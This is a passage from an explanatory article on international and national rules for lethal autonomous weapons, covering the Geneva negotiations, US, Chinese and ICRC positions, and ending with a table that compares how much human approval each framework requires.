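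The choice of words matters more in the Geneva expert group, where governments are arguing about international rules. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "judgment" because "control" might suggest that someone has to steer or approve the weapon during the attack. The group's drafts asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows much the same flexibility as "appropriate" in the American directive.

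The group's September 2026 report requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. An officer can meet this requirement before launch, so it does not put a human in the loop either. Türkiye likewise reads the text as letting people authorise a weapon's actions in advance.

On 21 November the parties to the convention gave experts until late 2028 to draw up international rules but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

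The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. It already promotes the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a 2023 statement that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Nonbinding rules leave a government free to change its policy if a rival fields weapons that react faster than people can. American officials have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

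China has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but a narrower one than treaty supporters want. Its 2022 working paper would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five features: they are lethal, receive no human intervention or control during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to expand their abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not apply to an armed drone that people can stop, even if they never do. The weapon would also have to kill indiscriminately, which humanitarian law already forbids.

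The ICRC's proposed binding rules would not require a person in the loop for every attack, since an autonomous missile used against warships in an otherwise empty sea could satisfy their limits on area, time and type of target. Campaign groups also want a treaty, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he described as "morally repugnant".

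The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence opinion and restrain the states that joined, but the countries with the largest programmes would probably stay outside it.

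### Who requires what

Humanitarian law applies to all these governments whatever happens in Geneva, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each engagement. The table compares it with the newer rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Source | What it asks for | Must a person approve each attack? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Verification, proportionality and precautions in attack | Not explicitly | Yes, on all parties to a conflict |
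| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgment; senior review of most autonomous weapons | No | Yes, inside the Pentagon, which can waive the review and rewrite the directive |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI memo (2021) | Oversight, verification and monitoring | No | Weakly; it is guidance and not an instruction |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Caution about over-reliance on AI; commanders stay responsible | No; it foresees AI initiating actions | It guides commanders but is not law |
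| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Controllable AI; an updated directive | No | Yes, on federal agencies, but nobody can enforce it in court |
| Senate committee's draft bill | Supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No, except for nuclear launches | Not law |
| Anthropic's proposed terms | No use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons | In effect yes, for attacks that use Claude | No; the Pentagon rejected them |
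| OpenAI's agreement | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Only if another rule does | Yes, on the two parties |
| British policy | Appropriate human oversight | No | Yes, inside the defence ministry |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care; clear human responsibility | No | A political commitment |
| Geneva expert group's report (September 2026) | Understanding of a weapon's anticipated effects | No | No; negotiators have until 2028 to draft an instrument |
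| ICRC proposal | Bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons; limits on others | No | Not unless states adopt it |
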